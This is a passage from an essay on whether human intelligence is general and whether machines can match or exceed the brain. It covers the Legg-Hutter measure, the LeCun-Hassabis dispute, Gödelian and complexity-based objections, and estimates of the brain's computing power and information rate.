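| Maze specialist | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| All-rounder | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.53 |

The maze specialist wins on the first machine, although it is nearly useless at cards, and loses badly on the second.

Mathematicians can limit this effect, but not enough to remove the problem. A program for one universal computer also runs on another if someone adds an interpreter, so the program lengths needed on the two computers never differ by more than a fixed number of bits. This difference is small relative to the length of a very long program. But each extra bit halves the weight, so an interpreter of just 100 bits could change a weight by a factor of about 10^30.

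Choosing a reference machine, like choosing a list of tasks, can therefore favour people or computers. The formula does not make the human score the highest possible. Goldfeder and colleagues report that Legg and Hutter thought human intelligence "far too limited" to be the standard.

Nobody can calculate the full sum either, because no program can find K for every environment. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that their measure would be difficult to turn into a practical test. Goldfeder and colleagues reject it as infeasible, arguing that no system with finite resources could do well in so many environments. But the formula gives every agent a score, including weak ones, and comparing two agents does not require either to do well everywhere.

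### LeCun against Hassabis

In December 2025, LeCun and Hassabis argued in public about whether human intelligence is general. LeCun said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence", because the term refers to human-level intelligence and humans are highly specialised. His main example was chess, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He said people are bad at chess because they lack the memory to explore many sequences of moves at once.

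He also explained why we fail to notice how specialised we are. According to Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025), he said that we are general "in all of the problems that we can imagine", but that there are many problems we cannot imagine.

Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in what it learns, but argued that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and AI foundation models are approximate Turing machines. He also found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747. Musk agreed with him.

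Hassabis uses "general" to describe what a system could learn in principle, while LeCun uses it to describe what people can learn with the brains and lifetimes they have. In their reply, Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that brains are approximately universal, but say that it would not matter if they were, because people with finite time, memory and attention can handle only a tiny part of all possible problems.

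Hassabis's point about Turing machines is also weaker than it looks, because a system that can run any program can't necessarily learn any program from experience. De Wynter proved that Age of Empires II is a universal computer, but that doesn't mean the game could learn medicine. The history of inventions is better evidence that people can learn a wide range of things, because evolution could not have prepared them for each invention they learned to make. LeCun could answer that this history includes only the inventions people managed to make, so we can't tell how many were beyond them.

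Chess is a poor example for LeCun's position, because it shows limited proficiency rather than limited versatility. Almost anyone can learn to play. LeCun tells Manyika that a $30 gadget can beat them, but someone who plays adequate chess, speaks two languages and repairs bicycles is still versatile. Fast Company mentions a similar objection, that people can be generalists without being the best at everything, particularly compared with a calculator.

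The claim about blind spots is partly right. People can describe many tasks that they cannot do, such as echolocating or multiplying thousand-digit numbers in their heads, so they are aware of some of their limits. But they may well overlook others, and a list of tasks they drew up would then make them look more general than they are. Goldfeder and colleagues suspect that people also treat human intelligence as general partly out of self-flattery.

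Neither man concludes that machines must fall short of people. LeCun tells Manyika he has no doubt that machines will eventually be as intelligent as humans in all domains. Kahn reports in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (2026) that Hassabis defined AGI in January 2026 as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans. That definition supports one of LeCun's complaints, that "general" is used to mean "human-level".

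### Counting what a brain can represent

LeCun's claim that people handle only a tiny part of all possible problems rests on a counting argument from an earlier interview, the AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose each fibre is either on or off, and the brain has to learn to classify each pattern of signals as yes or no. LeCun asks how many such yes/no functions exist, and how many of them the visual part of the brain could compute.

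Two fibres have four possible patterns. A function assigns yes or no to each pattern, so there are 2^4 = 16 functions. In general, n fibres have 2^n patterns and 2^(2^n) functions. Ten fibres allow more functions than there are atoms in the visible universe, and a million fibres allow 2^(2^1,000,000). In the interview, LeCun said 2^1,000,000, which is the number of patterns, but the correct figure strengthens his point.

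A system with b bits of memory can be in at most 2^b states, so it can represent at most 2^b different functions. To represent every function of n fibres, it needs at least 2^n bits. For 40 fibres, that is about 137 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Each additional fibre doubles the memory needed. A computer that used each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the visible universe as one bit could represent every function of only about 265 fibres.

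LeCun is therefore right that a brain can represent almost none of the functions of a million fibres, but the same is true of every other finite system, including any computer anyone could build. The argument shows only that no finite system is universal in this very demanding sense. It cannot show that brains are more specialised than machines, or that machines could not be more specialised than brains.

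Nearly all the missing functions also lack any pattern. The shortest way to describe one is usually to list its answer for every input, and fewer than one function in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than that list. A brain that cannot represent them may have lost nothing useful. LeCun replies that what looks random to us may have structure we are not wired to perceive. He gives the example of a gas, whose pressure and temperature we can measure. We treat the movements of its individual molecules as heat, even though there could be some strong pattern in them. That is possible, but counting functions does not show whether such a pattern exists or would be useful to know.

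A thought experiment from the same interview is more informative because it concerns a particular task. LeCun imagines cutting the optic nerve and reconnecting its fibres in a random but fixed order. All the information would still arrive, but neighbouring points in the world would end up far apart in the brain. He is sure that the person would never learn to see as well as before, even if the rewiring happened in infancy, because neurons in the visual cortex mostly connect to their neighbours.

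Nobody has run this experiment, but it shows how a brain could be specialised. An artificial network that connects every input to every unit in the next layer treats neighbouring and distant pixels alike, so it would learn equally well from scrambled and ordinary images. On ordinary images, though, it usually does worse than a network with local connections. Local connections build in the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, so they help only when that is true.

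A person could still use tools to get around the problem. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so a scientist who recorded the scrambled signals could work out which fibres carry signals from neighbouring points and build a device to put the signals back in order. LeCun's example is therefore good evidence that the visual cortex is specialised, but weaker evidence that the whole person is, because a person can also reason, experiment and use a computer.

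### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to give up AGI as a goal. They sort definitions of AGI by whether a system must already be able to do tasks or only be able to learn them, and by whether those tasks are all tasks, all important ones, or only those humans can do. They conclude that definitions covering every task are impossible to meet, while definitions based on human abilities are inconsistent because "general" then refers to a limited set of tasks.

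They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI) in its place. An SAI could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans cannot. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. An SAI must be able to learn a wider range of tasks than a human can, regardless of what it can do at the start.

Their objection to AGI is partly about words. SAI also has to go beyond people, but "any task humans can do" still makes them the minimum standard. Using "general" to mean "about as broad as a person" is not contradictory, just as a general hospital does not have to treat every disease. But the emphasis on learning is useful, because a test of existing skills can miss a system's ability to learn a new one within an hour.

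Measuring how fast systems learn still requires choosing tasks. Suppose one system learns bookkeeping in 2 hours and carpentry in 40, while another needs 10 hours for bookkeeping and 20 for carpentry. The second is faster on average, at 15 hours against 21. If bookkeeping counts nine times as much as carpentry, the first is faster, at 5.8 hours against 11. Goldfeder and colleagues leave open how to decide which tasks are useful, and regard the exact definition as largely separate from their argument. But that definition could determine which of two systems ranks higher. Researchers would also have to agree on when learning starts, as the case of LeCun's teenage driver showed.

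Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialised AI systems to outperform general ones. They argue that the same AI should not fold both proteins and laundry, because it would probably do each worse than a specialist would. They allow for an exception if the system specialises internally. Some large models already do this by sending different inputs to different parts of the network.

The ability to copy models considerably weakens the case against broad machines. A person who trains as a surgeon can't spend those same years learning plumbing. Engineers can copy a model, train one copy on proteins and another on laundry, and add software that sends each job to the right copy. Each copy is a specialist, but the user has a single system that does both.

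## Arguments that machines cannot match or exceed the brain

Unlike LeCun and Hassabis, some philosophers and scientists think that machines must always fall short of human intelligence. Any argument for this view that also implies evolution could not have produced the brain must contain a mistake, because the brain exists. Showing that engineers can never copy a brain would not be enough to prove the view, because they might still build a different kind of machine that is just as versatile.

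### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a list of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving statements from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1931, the logician Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic cannot prove some true statements.

Gödel encoded statements and proofs as numbers, so that a system about numbers can describe its own proofs. He then constructed a sentence, G, that amounts to "This system cannot prove G." If the system proved G, it could also prove that a proof of G exists, which contradicts G. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, so G is true.

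The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's incompleteness theorem separates minds from machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose later defended the idea. The theorem shows that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic has a sentence, G, that is true but that the system cannot prove. A computer that proves theorems by running a fixed program is equivalent to a formal system, so if that system is consistent, the computer can never prove its G. Lucas argued that a person can see that G is true, and he concluded that no machine can be a complete model of the mind.

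Lucas's argument depends on the person seeing that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if the system is consistent, and the computer can prove this conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, the person must also know that the system is consistent. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) presents the argument as the claim that no sufficiently expressive system can prove its own consistency, but insightful people can "intuit" that many such systems are consistent. But Lucas's argument requires more than this, because people would have to recognise the consistency of whatever system, with axioms that might fill a library, matches all their own mathematical abilities.

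People have misjudged the consistency of much shorter systems. Gottlob Frege spent years on a set of axioms for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that they led to a contradiction. People's own beliefs may also be inconsistent, and Gödel's theorem would then not apply to a machine with the same beliefs. Lucas answered that people drop a contradiction once they notice it, whereas an inconsistent machine would prove any statement. But engineers can write a program that withdraws a statement when it finds a contradiction.

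Penrose tried to avoid the problem in a later version, which *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes. Suppose a formal system F contains every method of proof available to humans. Someone who trusts those methods and supposes that they are F should also trust F′, the system formed by adding this supposition to F. They should therefore accept the Gödel sentence G for F′. Because they reached G using only human methods and the supposition, F′ should be able to prove it, but Gödel's theorem implies that it cannot. Penrose concludes that no such F exists.

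The contradiction also depends on the assumption that people know their own methods are sound, meaning that the methods never lead to a falsehood. Dropping that assumption removes the contradiction too. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists a theorem by Martin Löb which implies that a consistent formal system cannot, in general, prove its own soundness. If people are such systems, they cannot prove theirs either.

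An old reply to Lucas applies Gödel's method to Lucas himself. He would contradict himself by asserting the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence," but anyone else can see that it is true. Nobody concludes from this that other people have a power of insight that Lucas lacks.

Recent work on the limits of AI often avoids Lucas's conclusion. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) applies incompleteness to LLMs but accepts that human reasoning has the same limit if it is a finite formal system. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) also draws on Gödel without claiming to separate AI from human reasoning. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) goes further and claims that ordinary arithmetic can verify its own consistency, if consistency is understood as a property of the derivations themselves rather than as the single sentence Gödel used. Machines would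 then not have the limit that Lucas described. But such a proof would not remove doubts about a system's consistency, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency.

Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, they would have shown only that there is one kind of mathematical statement that people can recognise as true and computers cannot prove. A computer with this weakness could still learn more trades and languages than any person. Penrose also thinks the brain is physical, and suggests that it uses some process no computer can simulate. If such a process evolved in brains, engineers might one day build it into a machine.

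Gödel's invention may be better evidence of human versatility than the truth of G. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) calls it "reflexive mathematics", in which mathematicians turn their own practice into something they can study. Turing did the same when he analysed how a person calculates by following rules. Whether a language model could invent something comparable is an open question that the incompleteness theorem does not settle.

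### The brain as a complex system

In 2023, Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, offered an argument that does not depend on any special human insight. In simplified form, it has four steps:

1. AGI requires software that emulates the human brain and nervous system. (They define AGI as AI that is at least as intelligent as humans, or that copes about as well with the problems of the human world.)
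2. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.

They conclude that AGI will never be possible, and they think engineers cannot build a machine with even the general intelligence of a crow.

They use "complex system" to mean something more than a complicated system. The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, discusses seven features that they attribute to complex systems. For example, parts enter and leave the system, an outside supply of energy keeps it from settling down, and tiny initial differences can grow into large ones. Turbulence is one of their simplest examples.

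Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that "cannot" could mean either that no known method works or that no method could ever work. Landgrebe and Smith claim the second, and compare it to Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. Turing derived a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists, but Landgrebe and Smith derive no contradiction from the assumption that AGI is possible. They show that existing methods fail, and cite Feynman and Heisenberg, who thought the necessary advance would never come. They also liken AGI to a perpetual-motion machine, but no known law rules out AGI the way the laws of physics rule out perpetual motion.

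Rapaport also doubts that AGI needs such a detailed model. He distinguishes simulating a system, which means producing the same results by any method, from emulating it, which means also going through the same steps. An AGI has to produce results within the range of human ability, and people differ so much that there is no single brain to reproduce. Useful models also leave things out; a hot-air balloonist, for example, would gain nothing from tracking every atom of gas in the balloon.

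Landgrebe and Smith can answer that they do not require a perfect model. Simon explains that they count a model as adequate if its errors do not matter for its purpose. They have since argued that nobody can model even a foraging parrot's intelligence at any level of exactness.

The dispute is then about whether errors in a simulated brain would make it less intelligent or only make it differ from the original. A weather simulation soon departs from the real weather because small errors grow, but a month later it can still show realistic weather. A simulation built from a scan of someone's brain might likewise stop behaving like that person but still think as well as a person.

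Simon raises a similar problem for the claim that people, unlike computers, cope with unpredictable surroundings. People do not cope either if coping means doing as well as someone with accurate models of the weather and the stock market, and if it means getting by without such models, computers may be able to do that too. For example, the equations for how several bodies move under one another's gravity generally have no exact solution, but NASA has used approximations to collect samples from one asteroid and change the course of another.

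The first step of the argument is the weakest, because it assumes that there is only one way to build AGI. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who pointed out that we can fly without understanding feathers. Similarly, developers built language models that hold conversations without starting from a predictive model of the brain or of conversation, which the argument treats as necessary. Landgrebe and Smith thought it impossible even to begin collecting the data to train a network that could respond appropriately in any conversation, but GPT-4.5 has since passed Jones and Bergen's Turing test. Landgrebe and Smith's claim that LLMs understand nothing they write is a separate objection.

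Evolution produced the brain without a mathematical model of it. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that evolution isn't engineering, but engineers who train a neural network also set up the process without knowing in detail what the network will learn. Herzog, Doerig and Sachse (2023) argue in *Why computational complexity may set impenetrable barriers for epistemic reductionism* that complexity could make it impossible to explain the mind in terms of physics, even if the mind is entirely physical. That would limit what we can explain, but engineers can build things they cannot fully explain.

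### Learning to behave like a human

A program that behaves like a human might exist and still be too hard to find, as van Rooij, Guest and colleagues argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They grant that thinking is a form of computation. They then imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect records of what people do in different situations and can use any method of machine learning, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than a fixed limit, such that

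probability that A(s) is in B_s ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation, A(s) is what the program does in it, B_s is the set of things a person might do in it, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. The fraction |B_s| / |B| is the chance that a random choice looks human. The program must beat that chance by ε(n), a margin that may shrink, but not too fast, as the length n of the situation's description increases. For example, if a person might do any of 4 things out of 100 possible behaviours, a random choice looks human 4% of the time, and a program that managed 5% could be good enough. Dr. Ingenia may fail on most attempts, as long as the chance of success isn't negligible.

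Van Rooij and colleagues connect this task to a problem that Shuichi Hirahara proved hard in 2022. The problem is to decide, from examples with yes-or-no answers, whether some short, fast program gets every answer right or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast method that worked on any data, the problem could be solved by running that method on the examples and checking whether the resulting program beats a coin toss.

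Hirahara's problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast way to solve it would also give fast solutions to a huge family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Dr. Ingenia's task is intractable, meaning that even under ideal conditions the computation required becomes unmanageable as situations grow more complex. They consider it astronomically unlikely that engineers will build anything like a human mind in the next few decades.

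Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds that the two problems differ. Hirahara's examples can follow any pattern that a computer can generate quickly, including one produced by a cryptographic function, which engineers design so that nobody can work backwards from its outputs. Dr. Ingenia only has to learn from human behaviour, which has much more structure. People's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess.

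To show that the gap matters, Guerzhoy applies the proof to a different task. If Dr. Ingenia has to learn whether pictures are brighter or darker than medium grey, every step still holds, so the proof would show that learning this easy task is intractable. A problem can be hard in general and still have many easy cases, so van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

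Guerzhoy finds the closest thing to an answer in their paper and in van Rooij's online posts, which is that the proof covers only data a computer can generate in a reasonable time. He points out that this still includes much data that no human would produce. One could also defend the proof by saying that people can carry out any algorithm, so their behaviour includes the hard patterns too. But people usually need pen and paper for long calculations. Leaving the written steps out of the records of their behaviour makes the task artificially hard, and including them may make the pattern much easier to learn.

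Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that learning will succeed. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) finds a similar weakness in other arguments: even those that researchers can state mathematically are "far from admitting proof", often because a result about the worst case may not hold for the average case.

Language models already choose human-like replies far more often than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues respond that this performance cannot scale up. Their theorem describes how difficulty grows with the length of a situation, so it is compatible with success at any particular length and gives no estimate of when models should start to fail.

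Children are another problem for a broad reading of the theorem, because they learn to behave like the people around them from far fewer examples than Dr. Ingenia has. They manage this partly because evolution has given them brains suited to the task. Guerzhoy points out that a machine's learning method can also have built-in assumptions, or "inductive biases", that fit its data. Nobody has shown that engineers cannot find a suitable set for human behaviour.

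The theorem also applies only to systems that learn by imitating people. A system that learns mathematics by checking its own answers doesn't need records of what people do, and it may find proofs that no person has thought of.

### Bodies and situations

Other critics think it is a mistake to look for the right program at all. In his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that human thinking mostly does not consist of following logical rules. A cyclist, for example, knows how to balance but usually cannot state any rules for it. Most AI researchers at the time were trying to write knowledge down as explicit rules, and Dreyfus was right that this approach would not produce general intelligence.

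Neural networks avoid part of Dreyfus's objection because they learn from examples, without anyone writing the rules. He also thought that skill depends on having a body and needs. A hungry person in a kitchen notices the bread before the wallpaper, but a machine without needs has no such reason to treat one fact as more relevant than another. This is a serious objection to a program that only stores facts, but training can teach a network what is relevant to a task.

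A related view is that intelligence consists of a continuous exchange with the surroundings. The philosopher Tim van Gelder illustrated this with James Watt's governor for steam engines. When the engine speeds up, weighted arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine without any calculation. If human skill works like this, a person catching a ball may not be running a program. However, the governor is a machine, so the example cannot show that machines lack this kind of skill. A digital controller can also regulate an engine by calculating how far to open the valve.

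In 2022, Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman made an argument more directly about versatility. Nobody could list all the uses of an object in advance. A screwdriver turns screws, but it can also open a paint tin, prop up a window or scratch a message into a wall. They argue that an algorithm can work only within the possibilities its programmers defined, while living things discover new ones because they have goals of their own and must act to survive.

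A program does not need a complete list of an object's uses to find a new one. Similarly, programs keep proving new theorems even though Gödel showed that no consistent formal system can prove every truth of arithmetic. A language model can suggest an unusual use for a screwdriver by combining what it has learned about screwdrivers and windows. Roli and colleagues could reply that the model only recombines uses people have written about, and that it doesn't care whether the window stays open. Tests with unfamiliar objects could show how far recombination goes. Caring about the result may not be necessary, since people can find a use for a screwdriver on somebody else's behalf.

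If these arguments work, they show that a program without a body would lack some of the range of human abilities. They do not rule out evolved brains, which come with bodies and needs, or robots, because engineers can give a machine a body and a goal such as keeping its battery charged. Roli and colleagues would say that this goal belongs to the engineer, but people also have goals they did not choose, such as satisfying hunger.

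### Whether a maker can build something more capable

In 1843, Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Alan Turing answered in 1950 that machines often took him by surprise. He also suggested building a machine that could learn as a child does, so its maker would not have to supply all its knowledge.

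Some people draw the stronger conclusion that a maker can never build something more capable than itself. Chess is a counterexample, since most chess programmers would lose to their own programs. Those programs are better at only one task, but some students surpass their teachers in general. Thousands of people also contribute to a modern AI system, using the knowledge of earlier generations. Even if the system could not be more capable than all of them together, it could still be more capable than any one of them.

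The programmer Winston Ewert makes the claim mathematically in *Programmer*. No program can determine for every program whether it will stop, so he considers "partial halting detectors", which get the answer right for some programs. He argues that obtaining an accurate detector requires using a more powerful one. If so, people could build only AI systems with weaker detectors than their own, and those systems could build only systems with still weaker detectors.

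Simple programs are counterexamples to the claim that only a more powerful detector can produce a detector. One such program runs any program it receives for up to a billion steps and reports whether that program has stopped. If its author raises the limit to two billion, it will identify more of the programs that stop, though the author has not become any better at the task. It never recognises a program that will run forever, but another simple program can search for a proof of that from a fixed set of axioms. The author must choose reliable axioms but need not be able to find the proofs. Such searches can be hopelessly slow, so although they refute the claim, they are a poor way to build an AI.

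It is also unclear how well people can tell whether a program will eventually stop. *GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025) points out that LLMs cannot solve this "halting problem" in general, however convincing their answers look. As far as anyone knows, people can't either. For example, a program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop when it finds one that isn't the sum of two prime numbers. Mathematicians have wondered since the 18th century whether such a number exists and still don't know, so nobody can yet say whether the program would stop.

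Ewert accepts that his argument would rule out evolved brains. He argues that natural selection is too simple a process to have produced a powerful halting detector, and concludes that the human mind comes from an intelligence that does not work by computation. But if evolution did produce the brain, then a simple process produced something far more capable than itself, and Ewert's premise is false.

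### What the existence of the brain shows

The brain also supports an argument that machines can match it. If the brain is a physical object and its abilities come from what its parts do, then at least one arrangement of matter has a human range of abilities, so no law of nature can forbid such an arrangement. Several of the critics accept much of the premise. Landgrebe and Smith assume that complex systems obey the laws of physics, and van Rooij and colleagues grant that thinking is computation. Ewert, who thinks the mind has a non-physical source, would reject the premise.

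The argument does not show that computer chips can do what brains do, because living cells might have some property that versatility requires and chips lack. To argue from this possibility that machines cannot match the brain, someone would have to identify the property, explain why versatility depends on it, and show that engineers could not build it into anything other than living cells.

The argument also does not show that building such a machine is practical. Van Rooij and colleagues quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread". Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first brains to ours, and engineers cannot learn how to do it faster just from the fact that it succeeded.

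There is no known reason to think that the brain is the most versatile system physics allows, although this is possible in theory and would mean that machines could not exceed its versatility. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, which is not always the ability to learn more kinds of task. It also modifies existing bodies and cannot start again from a better design. In human eyes, for example, the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they pass through the retina, while octopus eyes have the fibres behind these cells and no blind spot.

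The human brain also has to grow in a womb, fit through a birth canal and run on energy from food. Engineers have to consider cost and heat, but they can build a machine as large as a warehouse and supply it from a power station. The fastest land animals are much slower than a racing car, though running has been evolving for far longer than engineers have been building cars.

A machine could be more versatile than any person without having a higher kind of intelligence. Even if it learned each occupation no faster than an ordinary person, copies trained in different occupations and working as a single system could do more jobs than anyone has time to learn.

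## Measurements of the brain as a computing system

Anyone who thinks living cells have a property that machines lack has to find it in the brain. For decades, neuroscientists have counted the brain's parts, timed its signals and measured its energy use. None of these quantities is a direct measure of versatility, so each matters only if it affects what a brain can do or learn.

### Neurons, synapses and watts

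A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and, when their combined effect is strong enough, sends out a brief electrical pulse called a spike. The spike affects other neurons through junctions called synapses. Azevedo and colleagues (2009) dissolved the brains of four men into an even suspension and counted the cell nuclei in samples of it. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) quotes their average of 86.1 billion neurons, plus or minus 8.1 billion. Nobody has counted the synapses in a whole human brain, but estimates usually range from 10^14 to 10^15.

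Neuron counts are poor evidence of versatility. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, about three times as many as a person, but people don't generally consider elephants more versatile. Most of an elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, so the number in particular regions may matter more than the total.

The brain runs on about 20 watts, or about 410 kilocalories a day. That is remarkably little, though a pocket calculator uses far less power and does far fewer things. The brain is also far from the physical limit on energy efficiency. At body temperature, erasing one bit releases at least 3 × 10^−21 joules of heat. *Brain activity and cognition*, a 2015 article, cites measurements of visual neurons in blowflies, which use about 5 × 10^−14 joules per bit. That is more than ten million times the minimum, but it was still much more efficient than the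 computers of the time. If human neurons use similar amounts of energy, physics would allow a machine to do the same work with much less.

### How much computation could do the brain's work

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for the funder Open Philanthropy about how much computation would be enough to match the brain. He measured computation in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication.

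In a shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith explains the method he trusts most. Each neuron probably spikes between once every ten seconds and once a second. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses every second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each arrival, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. Carlsmith thinks this range could also cover learning, and guesses that the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that spread between cells, would not add much.

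Another method estimates the brain's computing power from software that already does part of its job. One image classifier needs about 10^9 operations per picture, and people recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that rate takes about 10^10 operations per second. Carlsmith assumes that human-level recognition would take 100 times as much, and that recognition uses between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second. He calls his figures for these two assumptions "very made-up", and other choices widen the range.

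| Starting point of the estimate | Operations per second for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Signals between neurons, plus learning | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Image classifiers, scaled up from the visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Neural-network models of the retina, scaled up | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Communication between neurons, compared with supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Minimum energy for erasing bits, on 20 watts | At most about 7 × 10^21 |

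The last figure is not a strict ceiling, because the brain may compute in ways that erase fewer bits than ordinary computer arithmetic does. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough for the task, and gives less than a 10% chance that it requires more than 10^21. He stresses that experts disagree.

In 2020, an Nvidia V100 chip cost about $10,000 and could do up to 10^14 operations per second. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, does about 10^15 at similar precision, so a single chip reaches Carlsmith's central figure, though it draws up to 700 watts. If he is roughly right, arithmetic speed does not limit what today's machines could learn, but the range of things they can do now depends on having the right software.

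Memory could be a tighter limit. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) multiplies 10^14 synapses by 5 bits each, which comes to about 60 terabytes (the paper rounds it to 50). An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding a value for every synapse would take nearly 800 of them.

Such totals explain little, as the worm *C. elegans* shows. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote his report, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations. Because the worm has so few neurons, computing power can hardly have been the main obstacle.

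### Imitating a single neuron

A unit in an artificial network adds up its inputs and responds to the total. Real neurons do more, but Carlsmith's preferred range assumes that fairly simple models can still replace them. A 2021 study by David Beniaguev and colleagues, included in his doctoral thesis *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023), casts some doubt on this assumption.

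Researchers built a detailed simulation of a large neuron from the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and trained artificial networks to predict, to the millisecond, when it would spike. The networks needed five to eight layers to predict well. When the researchers removed NMDA receptors from the simulated neuron, one hidden layer was enough. These receptors make neighbouring synapses respond much more strongly when they are active together, so each branch of a neuron can do some computing before its signals reach the cell body.

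Carlsmith notes that using networks like these for every neuron could raise the requirement for a whole brain to about 10^21 operations per second. But the estimate also depends on the kind of network used. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) describes a model with built-in memories that fade at different speeds. The model matched the same kind of simulated neuron with a few thousand adjustable numbers, where the earlier type of network had used millions. If each of those numbers takes two operations every millisecond, 10^11 such models would need about 10^18 operations per second, which is a thousandth of the 10^21 figure but ten times the top of Carlsmith's preferred range.

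Even the smaller model may reproduce details that do not affect what a brain can do. Simulating a transistor exactly also takes a lot of computing, though in a computer chip the transistor only has to switch on and off. The models in both studies imitate a simulated neuron because nobody can yet record all the inputs to a living one at once. The studies are good evidence that comparing the number of neurons with the number of artificial units underrates the brain. They do not show that the brain has a wider range of abilities, since engineers can use several units for each neuron.

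### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister instead measured how much information a whole person handles per second while doing a task. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist's output is about 10 bits a second.

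Slow finger movements do not explain this figure, because people also take in information slowly. In blindfolded speedcubing, contestants inspect a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. There are about 43 quintillion possible scrambles, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. A record holder inspected the cube for 5.5 seconds, which is a rate of 11.8 bits a second.

The figure of 10 bits a second is approximate. The rates that Zheng and Meister collected range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. Their rates for listening to English (13) and for speech in 17 languages (39) probably differ because the calculations make different allowances for how predictable speech is. All of these rates are far below the 1.6 billion bits a second that the colour-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit.

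The calculation counts only differences that change the outcome of the task. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, it counts pressing a different key but not pressing the same key slightly harder. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei accepted the estimate for conscious tasks, but told The New York Times (2024) that it leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate". His objection matters for comparisons with machines because Moravec's paradox is about those unconscious skills.

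A person can produce a wide range of outputs even at a low information rate. At 10 bits a second, a person chooses among 1,024 possibilities every second, so a minute's typing could produce any of 2^600 texts. The rate matters more for the range of things a person can learn, because it limits how much they can deliberately take in. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who absorbed 10 bits a second for 100 years without sleeping would acquire less than 4 gigabytes.

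People also do such tasks one at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Meister told Scientific American that almost nothing is known about why. One suggestion is that brains first evolved to steer a body, which can only move in one direction at a time.

By the calculation used for a typist, a language model that writes 60 words a second produces about 300 bits a second. Zheng and Meister predict that, because computing power keeps doubling, machines will excel at every task people now do. Speed alone can't guarantee that, because a robot that lacks a method for tying shoelaces still can't tie them with a faster processor.

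### What a child learns from

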